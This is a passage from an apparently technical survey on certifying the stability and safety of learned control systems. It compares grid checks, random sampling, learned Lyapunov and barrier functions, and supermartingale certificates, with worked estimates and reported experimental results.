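Reported running times are consistent with this limit. Shih and colleagues cite another group's computation that took three days for a four-variable system. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) needed 1.6 hours on a 2015 laptop for a different four-variable system with 5.76 million grid points. The same group considered a ten-variable quadrotor model that omits the heading and its rate of change. A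 grid with 50 points per axis would have 9.8 × 10¹⁶ points. At their estimate of a thousandth of a second per point, the computation would take about three million years.

Fifty points per axis is a coarse grid. For ten variables and τ = 0.01, the formula (q/τ)^q gives a thousand points per axis, because the Lyapunov check needs a worst-case margin to guarantee that its result holds for the states between grid points. The Hamilton-Jacobi solver approximates the values between points, so it can use far fewer points, but its result is not a proof in the same strict sense.

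Exact values still cannot be computed on a grid for a quadrotor with ten variables, according to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), which uses a learned approximation instead. In simulated flights among spherical obstacles, the quadrotor collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs, depending on the setting. The ranges for two competing approximations were 0.05% to 0.60% and 0.10% to 13.2%. Among dense obstacles, the new method recognised only 79% of the reference safe set. These are good results for a learned method, but the remaining collisions show that a state it classifies as safe may not be.

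### Deciding stability is hard in general

The adversary argument does not apply to a program that reads the formula of the dynamics, but complexity theory still limits what such a program can do. In *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields*, Ahmadi (2011) proved that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a continuous-time system ẋ = f(x) is asymptotically stable when every term of f has degree three, such as x₁³ or x₁²x₂. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even if all the coefficients are small.

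The proof turns a puzzle about on-off switches into a question about stability. Each rule of the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "switch 1 is on", "switch 2 is off" and "switch 4 is on", and requires exactly one of them to be true. Ahmadi represents each switch by a variable x_i and adds up penalties. The penalty x_i²(1 − x_i)² is zero only if x_i is 0 or 1. For the rule above, the penalty is

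(x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₄ − 1)²

and for switches set to 0 or 1 it is zero only if exactly one condition is true. The sum of all penalties therefore reaches zero if the puzzle has a solution, and is positive everywhere if it has none. With one more variable, Ahmadi converts this sum into a polynomial V whose terms all have degree four. V is never negative, and it is zero somewhere other than the origin exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

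He then defines a system that always moves downhill on V, ẋ = −∇V. If the puzzle has no solution, V is a Lyapunov function and the system is stable. If it has a solution, V has another lowest point away from the origin. The slope is zero at that point, so a system that starts there stays there. A fast test for stability would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The first half of the proof shows that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is positive away from the origin is already NP-hard. So given a candidate Lyapunov function v, it can be hard to confirm that v is positive, even before checking that v decreases along trajectories.

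Problems with few variables can also be hard. Ahmadi showed that stable cubic systems with only two variables may need polynomial Lyapunov functions of arbitrarily high degree, whereas a stable linear system always has a quadratic one. For cubic systems, nobody knew in 2011 whether any algorithm could always decide stability in finite time, and *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) still listed this as an open question.

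These results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that always gives the right answer, but fast methods may still exist for the machines people want to control. Those machines, such as drones, are very different from a system built from a logic puzzle, and many have a special structure that makes the check easier. A verifier can also be useful even if it answers "don't know" when a case is too hard.

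### Homogeneous systems

A system is homogeneous of degree one if scaling the state scales the next state by the same factor, so f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ > 0. Linear systems have this property, as do some nonlinear ones, such as x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)|.

*Data-Driven Stability Verification of Homogeneous Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Lavaei, Mohajerin Esfahani and Zamani, 2022) uses this property to reduce the check to the unit sphere, the set of states at distance 1 from the equilibrium. The method uses a v that is also homogeneous, so v(λx) = λ^ν v(x) for some whole number ν, and requires v(f(x)) ≤ γv(x) for some γ below 1. If this holds at a state x on the sphere, multiplying both sides by λ^ν shows that it also holds at λx. Every state except the equilibrium is a multiple of a state on the sphere, so the whole system is stable. Because the sphere doesn't come near the equilibrium,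 this check also avoids the gap that the ordinary grid test always leaves there.

But the sphere has only one dimension fewer than the state space. Any closed surface around the equilibrium would do, so we can adapt the earlier count by using the faces of the cube. For a quadrotor, the cube has 24 faces with 11 dimensions each, and covering them with τ = 0.01 takes about 7 × 10³⁴ points. This is 130 times fewer than before but still far too many, and a real quadrotor isn't homogeneous anyway.

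Lavaei and colleagues treated f as unknown and used measured transitions from random states on the sphere. Their first example was a DC motor with two state variables, current and speed. Using 3,147 transitions, they found that v passed with a margin of 0.0029, just above the 0.0028 that the Lipschitz argument required. They concluded that the motor is stable with a confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁷. The example is a weak test of the method because the motor is linear, and someone who knew that could determine its dynamics from two exact transitions from suitable states.

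The second example, a jet engine compressor, needed 8,792 transitions, but its published equations are not homogeneous. The first equation contains squared and cubed terms that no controller can cancel, because the control input does not appear in it. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the next value of x₁ is 0.98. Doubling x₁ to 2 gives 1.90 instead of the 1.96 that homogeneity would require. The engine may well be stable, but checking these equations on the unit circle does not prove it.

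### Networks of small subsystems

Splitting a machine into parts reduces the number of grid points much more. If the parts do not affect each other, the program can check them separately, so their grid points add up instead of multiplying.

Herbert and colleagues split their ten-variable quadrotor model into sideways, forward and vertical motion, which separate when the drone is close to hovering. The first two parts have four variables each (position, velocity, tilt and rate of tilt), and the third has only height and vertical speed. The safe set for the whole drone consists of the states in which all three parts are safe. The computation took 5,797 and 5,645 seconds for the two larger parts and 1.7 seconds for the smallest, a little over three hours in total, compared with three million years without the split.

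Two further techniques made it faster. The program first solved the problem on a coarse grid and used the result as a starting point for the fine one, which reduced the total to under five minutes. When new data changed the estimated strength of the wind, it started from the old safe set and needed about two minutes. (A Gaussian process supplied the wind estimates, so the guarantee has the same statistical conditions as in the 2017 paper.)

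The same idea works for Lyapunov functions. If each part has its own function and each function falls, their sum also falls. With τ = 0.01, the formula gives 10³⁰ points for all ten variables together, but only about 5 × 10¹⁰ for the three parts. At a billion tests per second, checking the three parts takes 51 seconds.

The parts of a real quadrotor affect each other. When the drone tilts, its rotors push it sideways with a force that depends on the total thrust, which also controls the height. The model leaves this connection out, so the computed safe set is reliable only near hovering, or if the allowance for disturbances is large enough to include the error. With Lyapunov functions, each part would need enough margin to withstand the worst-case effect of the others. Thin margins are already the main reason for a fine grid, so strong connections between parts can cancel much of the saving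 in grid points.

Chen and colleagues found an exact method for systems whose parts share a variable. Their example is a car with position (p_x, p_y) and heading θ that drives at constant speed. The changes in p_x and p_y each depend only on θ, so the model splits into the pairs (p_x, θ) and (p_y, θ). From a given state, the car cannot avoid being inside a rectangular obstacle at a given moment if every way of steering puts it there at that moment. This happens exactly when every way of steering puts p_x within the rectangle's width and every way of steering puts p_y within its height. The program can check these two conditions separately and combine the results without error. With 100 points per axis, the two smaller grids need 20,000 points in total, instead of a million for the full grid.

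This works because a rectangle combines a condition on p_x with a condition on p_y. A round obstacle can't be split this way, and enclosing it in a rectangle makes the result more cautious than necessary. The spherical obstacles in the 2026 quadrotor experiment have the same problem, which is probably why splitting could not replace a learned approximation there.

### Random sampling

A program can test random states instead of covering the region with a grid. Suppose that v fails to fall in a share ε of the region. The probability that n independent random states all miss this share is (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). If all n states pass, the failing share is therefore below ln(1/β)/n with confidence 1 − β. About 16,000 passing states are enough to show that the share is below 0.1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷. This number doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so it is the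 same for a pendulum and a quadrotor.

The weakness of this result is that a set of states can span much of a high-dimensional region along every axis while filling little of its volume. In twelve dimensions, a cube with 56% of the region's width along every axis contains only 0.1% of its volume. The Lyapunov proof is invalid if even a tiny part of the level set violates its conditions.

A random test can also miss states that the machine has to pass through, because a working controller drives the machine towards the equilibrium, and the region around the equilibrium has very little volume. If the level set is a twelve-dimensional ball with radius 1, the inner ball with radius 0.3 contains about one two-millionth of the volume, so 16,000 random states would almost certainly all miss it. A controller could therefore fail everywhere in the inner ball and still pass the test, even though every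 trajectory that starts outside the inner ball has to enter it to reach the equilibrium.

Lavaei and colleagues close such gaps with a Lipschitz constant, as in the grid test. Enough random states have to land near every point of the sphere, so the number of samples needed again grows with the dimension. For the motor, "near" meant within a distance of 0.04, and about 1.3% of random states on the circle fall that close to any given point. With twelve state variables, the share would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and reaching the same confidence would take at least 3 × 10¹⁷ measured transitions.

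## Learned Lyapunov functions and adaptive grids

A grid check can certify only level sets of v. If these differ in shape from the true region of attraction, part of that region stays uncertified no matter how many points the program tests. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, call this a shape mismatch and address it by training a neural network to serve as v. Their final check still uses points and a Lipschitz constant, so it scales no better with dimension. Other work reduces the number of points by making the grid fine only where the margin is small.

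### Shape mismatch

The level sets of a quadratic v are ellipses, but the pendulum's region of attraction has a different shape. At a lean of 40 degrees, the example rod from the first section falls if it starts from rest, but the motor can still catch it if it is swinging back at between about 38 and 305 degrees per second (ignoring friction). The recoverable states therefore form a slanted band in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and an ellipse centred on the upright position misses its far ends.

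More state variables can make the loss much worse. A quadrotor has twelve, and if its region of attraction were a box, no quadratic v could certify more than about 0.03% of it. This is because a quadratic v certifies an ellipsoid, and even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a twelve-dimensional box fills only that fraction of it. A small certified region also slows learning, because the learner may only experiment inside it.

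Sum-of-squares programming allows more flexible shapes. It requires v to be a sum of squares of polynomials, so v is never negative. An efficient optimiser then chooses the coefficients so that v also decreases. But the dynamics have to be polynomial, and someone has to decide in advance which terms v may contain.

### A network that is positive by construction

Richards and colleagues keep the idea of a sum of squares but replace the fixed terms with a neural network φ that has several outputs:

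v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x)

This is the sum of the squared outputs, so it is never negative and is zero only where every output is zero. If φ outputs zero only at the equilibrium, v is positive everywhere else.

Each layer of φ multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function to every entry. There are no biases, so zero always leads to zero. To make sure that nothing else does, W consists of two blocks, one on top of the other:

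W = [ GᵀG + εI ; H ]

G and H contain the trainable numbers, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant. For any nonzero input y, multiplying the top block by y from both sides gives |Gy|² + ε|y|², which is positive, so the top block can't turn y into zero and H can be anything. A layer must have at least as many outputs as inputs, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always sends some nonzero vector to zero. The activation function must also be zero only at zero. Tanh meets this condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not, because it turns every negative number into zero.

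Training can change G and H freely, and v stays positive. The pendulum network has three layers of 64 tanh units and 4,352 trainable numbers, compared with three coefficients for a quadratic v in two variables.

Positivity is only one of the conditions in Lyapunov's theorem. The program still has to check that v decreases and that the level set lies inside the region covered by the grid. The second check is needed because tanh never exceeds 1, so this v stays below 64 everywhere and a level set could in principle extend without limit.

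### Reshaping the level set

The policy stays fixed during training, and the program needs a simulator of the closed-loop system but not its equations. It starts with the largest level c for which V(c) passes the grid test. It then draws random states from a somewhat larger level set, V(αc) with α above 1, and simulates each for a fixed number of steps. The program labels a starting state safe if its trajectory ends in V(c), because every trajectory that enters a certified set converges. It labels all other states unsafe.

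Next, the program adjusts the weights so that v is below 1 at the safe states and above 1 at the unsafe ones. A safe state with v = 1.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and an unsafe state with v = 0.8 adds 0.2. If v rises over the next step from a safe state, the loss also increases by 1,000 times the rise divided by v. A rise of 0.01 at v = 1.3 adds about 7.7, far more than a wrong label does. After a few adjustments, the program repeats the grid test, finds the new largest level and starts again.

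Some labels may be wrong. For example, a safe state is labeled unsafe if it needs more steps than the simulation allows. Such errors can make the learned region smaller, but they can't make the certificate false, because the grid test comes after training and doesn't use the labels.

Richards and colleagues do not prove that the certified region grows or ever reaches the true one. The certified region can shrink from one round to the next, usually because v stops decreasing somewhere near the equilibrium, where v is almost flat. They divide the penalty by v to give states near the equilibrium more weight.

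On a real machine, a learner must not visit the states just outside the certified set, so Richards and colleagues suggest simulating them with the mean prediction of a Gaussian process. The labels are then only as accurate as the model, but the 2017 grid test with its confidence bounds could still supply the certificate. They did not run this combination.

### The pendulum comparison

Their experiment used a simulated pendulum with limited torque and a linear policy. They estimated the true region of attraction by simulating the system from every state on a grid. Over 18 rounds of ten gradient steps each, the share of this region covered by the network's certified level set approached 1.

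Richards and colleagues compared the network with two other choices of v, the quadratic function that belongs to the linear policy and a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree six. Both certified smaller regions than the network did. They plot these two regions without giving percentages, but describe the sum-of-squares region as small.

The result favours the network, but its flexible shape isn't the only reason. Both of the other functions were calculated for a pendulum with unlimited torque, whereas the network learned from simulations that included the torque limit. A quadratic v fitted to the same simulations might have done better than the one in the comparison, and would have shown how much of the gain comes from the network's flexible shape.

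To produce the certificate, the program runs the 2017 grid test on the points in order of increasing v. A network may need a finer grid than a quadratic v because the network's Lipschitz constant is harder to bound tightly. The usual bound multiplies the constants of the layers. If each of three layers has a constant of 2, the bound for φ is 8. Since |φ| is at most 1 inside the level set v ≤ 1, the bound for v there is 2 × 1 × 8 = 16, compared with 2 for x² on the interval from −1 to 1. With everything else equal, a constant eight times as large requires a grid eight times as fine along every axis.

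The test also fails close to the equilibrium, as it does for any v, and Richards and colleagues do not describe a separate certificate for that region.

### Fine grids only where the margin is thin

At each step, v decreases by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the equilibrium. A uniform grid fine enough to verify this decrease near the equilibrium therefore has most of its points farther away, where far fewer would be enough. An adaptive grid uses fewer points by spacing them more widely there.

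Let r be the distance from the equilibrium, measured by the largest deviation in any state variable. Suppose v falls by mr² at distance r, the region extends to r = 1, and the program has to certify the region down to r₀. A local Lyapunov function can cover the rest. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the change in v, and let C = L/m.

On a uniform grid, Lτ must be below mr₀², so τ is about r₀²/C. A cubic cell that extends τ to either side of its centre has volume (2τ)^q, and the region has volume 2^q. The number of cells is therefore about

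(C/r₀²)^q

which grows like r₀^(−2q) as r₀ shrinks.

An adaptive grid can use τ = r²/C at distance r. The thin shell between r and r + dr has volume q 2^q r^(q−1) dr. Dividing by the cell volume (2r²/C)^q and integrating from r₀ to 1 gives

C^q (r₀^(−q) − 1)

so the exponent of r₀ is half as large. With one constant L and only point values to go on, no method can do much better, by the lower bound in the previous section. Bachoc and colleagues also show that a simple algorithm comes close to this bound. It always splits the cell in which the function could still be highest, and its own bookkeeping takes time proportional to only about n log n for n evaluations.

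The last improvement is to let the Lipschitz constant vary as well. If F is about −mr², its slope shrinks in proportion to r, so the program can use the constant Lr at distance r. Then τ = r/C, and the same integral gives

q C^q ln(1/r₀)

Each halving of the distance now adds the same number of cells. Berkenkamp and colleagues get this effect by using local Lipschitz constants of v, because the slope of a quadratic v is also proportional to r. This may be why local constants made exploration much faster in their experiment.

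The table shows the results of the three formulas for r₀ = 0.1 and C = 4. This value of C is the ratio for the one-variable system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) with the composed constant 3.

| State variables | Uniform grid | Adaptive grid, one constant | Adaptive grid, local constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160,000 | 1,600 | 74 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 2,400 |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 57,000 |
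| 12 | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |

For six variables, reducing r₀ to 0.01 multiplies the three counts by 10¹², 10⁶ and 2, respectively. With local constants, the size of the gap therefore hardly affects the count.

The last column assumes C = 4, which is why checking a quadrotor may seem feasible. The controller from the previous section brings the state 1% closer to zero at each step, so v falls by only about 0.02r². The composed constant is about 4r, which makes C 200. At a billion tests per second, the check then takes 15 seconds for four variables, ten days for six, and 3.6 trillion years for twelve. The count still grows exponentially with the number of variables, at a rate that depends on the system and the quality of the constants.

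Better constants can therefore matter more than a better grid. In the last example, the slope of F itself is only about 0.04r, which would bring C down to 2. Bobiti and Lazar compute such slopes from the system's equations, which can't be done from point values alone. Even with good slopes, C can be large if v falls slowly in one direction and changes steeply in another, because the slow direction determines m and the steep one determines L.

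Splitting also quickly increases the number of boxes, since halving a twelve-dimensional box along every axis produces 4,096 smaller ones. Bobiti and Lazar's procedure can halve a box along only some of its axes, and halving it along three gives eight boxes. This helps if only a few state variables cause the failure.

### Barrier functions sampled in layers

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use the same principle for a different certificate. A discrete-time control barrier function h is at most zero in the set where the machine should stay and positive in unsafe states. For every state x in the set, some permitted action must lead to a next state x′ with

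h(x′) ≤ (1 − α) h(x)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a state with h = −1 must lead to a state with h at most −0.8. So h may rise towards zero but never above it, and the machine stays in the set forever.

This guarantee is weaker than a Lyapunov function's, since the machine doesn't have to settle anywhere. But the set doesn't need to contain an equilibrium, so there is no gap that requires a second function. In the example, the machine has to stay between 0.4 and 2.8 from the centre, because states closer in or further out are unsafe.

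The margin is thin near the edge of the set, where h is close to zero, and large deep inside. Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the set into layers by the value of h and sample each layer only as densely as necessary. At every sample they require the condition with rate α and an extra fall of δ. They then conclude that the condition holds between the samples with a weaker rate α′, if every state has a sample within

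ε = (δ + (α′ − α)|h|) / (L_h (L_f + 1 − α′))

where |h| is its value at the outer edge of the layer. In their example α = 0.2, α′ = 0.4, δ = 0.01, L_h = 1.69 and L_f = 1.43. By this formula, ε is about 0.003 near the edge of the set and about 0.04 in the innermost layer.

The example has two state variables, a neural network as h and a learned controller. Sampling the whole set at one density takes 2,788,210 samples. Using 32 layers takes 273,676, about a tenth as many, and the check took 15 seconds on a laptop with a graphics card. When α′ = 0.8 was accepted, the number fell from 2,064,837 to 111,581 with 11 layers, and the check took 5.7 seconds. The paper gives no time for the uniform check. The program draws samples from a larger, simpler set and discards those outside the layer, so the saving in time may be smaller than the saving in samples.

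The saving probably doesn't grow much with the number of state variables. A Lyapunov margin is thin around a single point, whereas this one is thin along the whole boundary, which has only one dimension fewer than the set. For a ball-shaped set, a rough calculation puts the saving at about the ball's radius divided by the thickness of the thin layer, whatever the dimension. The total number of samples still grows exponentially, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete acknowledge for their own bound on random samples.

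Their certificate also depends on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L_f. They use the steepest slope found between many random pairs of states, which can only underestimate the true constant. If the estimate is much too low, the checked samples are too far apart to support the certificate.

### Searching for counterexamples region by region

In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) let the program choose where to sample by looking for places where the proof fails. The system runs in continuous time, ẋ = f(x), and the program can ask for f at any state but can't see the formula. It knows a Lipschitz constant L of f. After a sample at z, the rate of change of V at any other state x satisfies

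V̇(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·f(z) + |∇V(x)| × L × |x − z|

where ∇V is the gradient of V. If the right-hand side is negative, V decreases at x.

This bound is often much tighter than a grid test on V̇, because V is known exactly and the program has to allow for error only in f. For example, let ẋ = −x and V = x²/2, so ∇V = x and L = 1. A sample at z = 0.5 gives f(z) = −0.5. For positive x, the bound is x × (−0.5 + |x − 0.5|), which is negative for every x between 0 and 1. A grid test would use V̇ = −x², which is −0.25 at the sample and has a slope of magnitude up to 2 on this interval, so the sample would verify only the states between 0.375 and 0.625.

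Near the equilibrium, V̇ usually shrinks like r² and |∇V| like r, where r is the distance from the equilibrium, so each sample covers a distance proportional to r. The method therefore gets the benefit of local Lipschitz constants while using only a single constant for f.

The program connects the samples into triangles, or into tetrahedra when there are three state variables. For each one, a solver searches for a state where the bounds from all the corners fail to show that V decreases. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the triangle passes. Otherwise, the program samples f at the state the solver found. If V doesn't decrease there, V is wrong, and the program fits a new quadratic V to all the samples so far. If V does decrease there, the triangle was too large, and the program splits it at the new sample.

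Hsieh and colleagues tested this on systems with two and three state variables, using a 20-core workstation. They stopped any run that reached four hours or 500,000 samples. For the last two systems in the table, which are standard test problems, they varied the radius of the region.

| System | State variables | Samples | Time | Proof found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 488 | 1.6 seconds | yes |
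| Car steering controller | 2 | 829 | 7.8 seconds | yes |
| Wheeled robot following a path | 2 | 9,825 | 25 seconds | yes |
| Pendulum with neural network controller | 2 | 78,182 | 55 seconds | no |
| "nonpoly2", radius 1 | 3 | 1,007 | 7.8 seconds | yes |
| "nonpoly2", radius 10 | 3 | 37,675 | 47 minutes | yes |
| "poly1", radius 1 | 3 | over 500,000 | not reported | no |

For the Van der Pol oscillator, an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues used nine million evenly spaced samples. The new method certified a region of about the same size with less than 0.01% as many samples. The two tasks differ somewhat, because the earlier method also designs controllers.

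The sampling check failed on the pendulum because its controller reacts very abruptly, which gives f a Lipschitz constant of 12,752, compared with 3 to 62 for the other three systems in that group. A proof for the pendulum would have needed triangles less than a ten-thousandth across. Only the check had failed, since a solver with access to the equations confirmed that the program's last V was a valid Lyapunov function on the region. The 2017 experiment also used a pendulum with a neural network policy, so the difficulty with this one is a bad sign for black-box checks.

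All these proofs leave out a ball around the equilibrium, with radius 0.1 in the standard test problems and 0.4 for the pendulum. Hsieh and colleagues also computed most of the Lipschitz constants from the test systems' equations, which are unavailable for a real black box. Like the 2017 algorithm, their method requires the learner to be able to start the machine in any state, which they acknowledge can be costly.

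No system in either 2025 paper has more than three state variables, so neither paper covers a cart-pole, which has four. Hsieh and colleagues report that the number of samples grows rapidly with the dimension. The number of regions per sample also grows, from about two triangles in the Van der Pol proof to about six and a half tetrahedra in the largest three-variable proof, and the solver has to search each region separately.

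## Grid checks for systems with random disturbances

So far, the state and the action have determined the next state exactly. With wind, varying friction or imprecise motors, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) adapts the grid check to such systems. The method requires a function to fall on average instead of at every step, so the program also has to average over the noise at every grid point.

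### A function that falls on average

The closed-loop system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) with v = x² satisfies the decrease condition at every nonzero state. With a random disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 added at each step, the system may move from x = 0.02 to 0.11, where v is about 30 times as high. It also can't stay at zero, because the next disturbance pushes it away. Lechner and colleagues therefore replace the equilibrium with a target set of some width and ask whether the system reaches this set and stays there.

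Requiring v to fall under every possible disturbance is often too strict, even outside the target set. Suppose the target set is |x| ≤ 0.2. Outside this set, a controller moves x closer to zero by 0.1 in 80% of steps, and a gust pushes x away from zero by 0.05 in the other 20%. Then v = |x| sometimes rises, but on average it falls by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07 per step.

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. Lechner and colleagues use a stricter version, the ranking supermartingale, which computer scientists had introduced to prove that randomised programs terminate. It is a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies

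E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside the target set, for some fixed ε > 0. Here ω is the random disturbance and E is the average over its possible values.

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target with probability 1. To see why, let T be the number of steps this takes. At each step, the expected value of V falls by at least ε times the probability that the system is still outside the target. Since V can't go below zero, these probabilities add up to at most V(x₀)/ε, where x₀ is the starting state. Their sum is also the expected value of T, so T is finite with probability 1. In the example, the system takes at most 0.7/0.07 = 10 steps on average to reach the target from |x| = 0.7.

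It follows that the chance of needing 100 steps or more is at most 10%. For systems that can't jump far in one step, Lechner and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks exponentially with time, and in the example it gives about 0.1%. They define the size of a jump as the distance the state moves, but the proof needs the change in V, which can be up to L_V times as large. (In the example L_V is 1, so the two are equal.)

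Older stochastic versions of Lyapunov functions must equal zero throughout the target set, which is awkward to enforce in a neural network. A ranking supermartingale can take any nonnegative values there. Its grid test also doesn't have to pass at states right next to an equilibrium, so it avoids the gap that the deterministic test leaves. However, this approach requires a separate proof that no disturbance can push the system out of the target set.

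### Training, averaging and checking

The policy is already trained and stays fixed. The program lays a grid over the states outside the target and simulates 20 random next states from each grid point. It then trains a network V so that the mean of V over these next states is sufficiently lower than V at the grid point. The program doesn't have to train V to be nonnegative, because it can add a constant to V afterwards.

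The 20 samples only estimate the average, so the program checks every grid point again with a guaranteed upper bound. A point passes if

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

K is the same constant as L_Δv in the 2017 paper. The old argument still works because, under the same disturbance ω, the next values of V from a grid point and a nearby state differ by at most the usual amount. This holds for every ω, so it also holds on average. When a grid point fails, the program simulates more next states from it to make the training data there more accurate, then retrains V. It repeats this until every point passes or time runs out.

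To bound the average, the program divides the possible disturbances into cells. It finds an upper bound on V over each cell by interval arithmetic, multiplies it by the cell's probability, and adds the results. Suppose that V at the next state is 0.3 + 0.1ω, where ω has a triangular distribution between −1 and 1 that peaks at zero. The true average is 0.3. A single cell gives 0.4, four equal cells give 0.325, and sixteen give 0.306. Overestimating the average makes it harder to verify the decrease in V that the test requires, so the cells can't be too coarse.

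Noise is therefore a second source of exponential growth. With k cells along each of p noise variables, the program has to evaluate k^p cells at every grid point, so the total is about

(q/τ)^q × k^p

The earlier estimate for one check of the cart-pole with τ = 0.01 was 26 seconds at a billion evaluations per second. Adding an independent disturbance to each of the four state variables, with ten cells per disturbance, multiplies that time by 10,000, to three days. A single gust that affects all four variables multiplies it only by ten, because the increase depends on the number of independent disturbances, not the number of variables they affect.

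### The first experiments

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with a limited control input and on an inverted pendulum. Both have two state variables and two noise variables. The state space contains the points where the absolute values of the two state variables add up to at most 0.5, and the target set contains those where they add up to at most 0.2.

They also tried a refinement step. If v falls on average at every grid point, but by less than the margin τK at some of them, the program divides the failing cells into cells a tenth as wide. The table shows the results on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

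| System | Refinement step | Training rounds | τ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | no | 4 | 0.002 | 559 seconds |
| Linear system | yes | 4 | 0.01 | 3,007 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | no | 5 | 0.002 | 2,020 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | yes | 2 | 0.01 | 176 seconds |

With refinement, the pendulum runs were more than ten times faster but the linear system runs were five times slower, and Lechner and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the system. They give no success rates over repeated runs. On a square grid, τ = 0.01 corresponds to about 4,200 points outside the target and τ = 0.002 to about 105,000, so these problems are small compared with those in the earlier sections.

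The pendulum also doesn't quite meet the conditions of the theorem, at least with the equations and sets as printed. A pendulum at rest at an angle of 0.2 radians is on the edge of the target set. To move inwards it needs angular velocity, but in one time step of 0.05 seconds this velocity adds 20 times as much to the sum as the decrease in angle subtracts. At best the velocity stays at zero, and then the noise in the angle pushes the pendulum out of the set half the time. The same happens at the outer edge, and V was not checked beyond it. The run shows that the program can find and check a suitable V, but the proof of stability is incomplete. Square regions could avoid this problem, because the pendulum could then gain inward speed without leaving them.

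### Reaching the target without entering unsafe states

A ranking supermartingale doesn't restrict where the system goes on its way to the target. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added unsafe states that the system must avoid with probability at least p. Their function V is nonnegative and has to meet three further conditions:

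- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average at every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before the system can become unsafe. By a classical result, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with one euro and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding twenty. The third condition also ensures that V can't stay between the two levels forever, so with probability at least 95% the system reaches the target without becoming unsafe.

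In the deterministic theorem, a system that starts in a level set of v never leaves it. Noise can push the system out of any level set, and the ratio between two levels limits how likely that is. The method can't give p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

The program now trains V and the policy together. Žikelić and colleagues compared this with the older approach, which trains V only to prove that the system reaches the target and then reads off how high V is at the unsafe states. All three systems have two state variables, and the table gives the highest probability each approach certified.

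| System | V trained for both goals | V trained only for reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering between two obstacles | 90.4% | none |

These figures are lower bounds, so the controllers may be much safer than the certificates can show.

In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started from policies with a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the program found no certificate for any of the systems. When it could also change the policy, it certified probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still found no certificate for the pendulum. The program can therefore repair some bad policies, though it needs a reasonable starting point. The 96.7% is higher than the result with full initial training, which suggests that the certified probability varies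 with the training run and isn't a good measure of a policy's quality.

### Why high probabilities need small Lipschitz constants

A probability of 92% is too low for most dangerous machines, but raising it makes V very steep. In the pendulum task, the distance between the starting states and the unsafe states is 0.3. For p = 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 to a million over this distance, so L_V is at least 3.3 million. At a starting state outside the target, V can't fall by more than 1, so τK must be below 1 and τ below 3 × 10⁻⁷. A uniform grid would need more than 20 trillion points for two state variables.

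Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of this function. Its values then only have to rise from 0 to 13.8, and the lower limit on L_V drops from 3.3 million to 46. If V is now the logarithm, the test becomes

log E[exp(V(next state))] < V_min − τK

where V_min is a lower bound on V over the whole cell, again from interval arithmetic. K no longer has to cover the change in the present value of V, so it shrinks to L_V L_f (L_π + 1).

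The logarithmic test can use a coarser grid because it measures errors as ratios. Moving from the grid point to a nearby state changes the logarithm by at most τK, so it multiplies the original function by at most e^(τK). For example, with p = 99.99%, K = 20 and τ = 0.001, at a state where the original function is 148, the logarithmic test requires the function's average at the next step to be below 145.5. The ordinary test uses the function's steepest slope at every state, so here it requires an average below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. To allow 145.5, the ordinary test would need a grid more than 60 times as fine along every axis.

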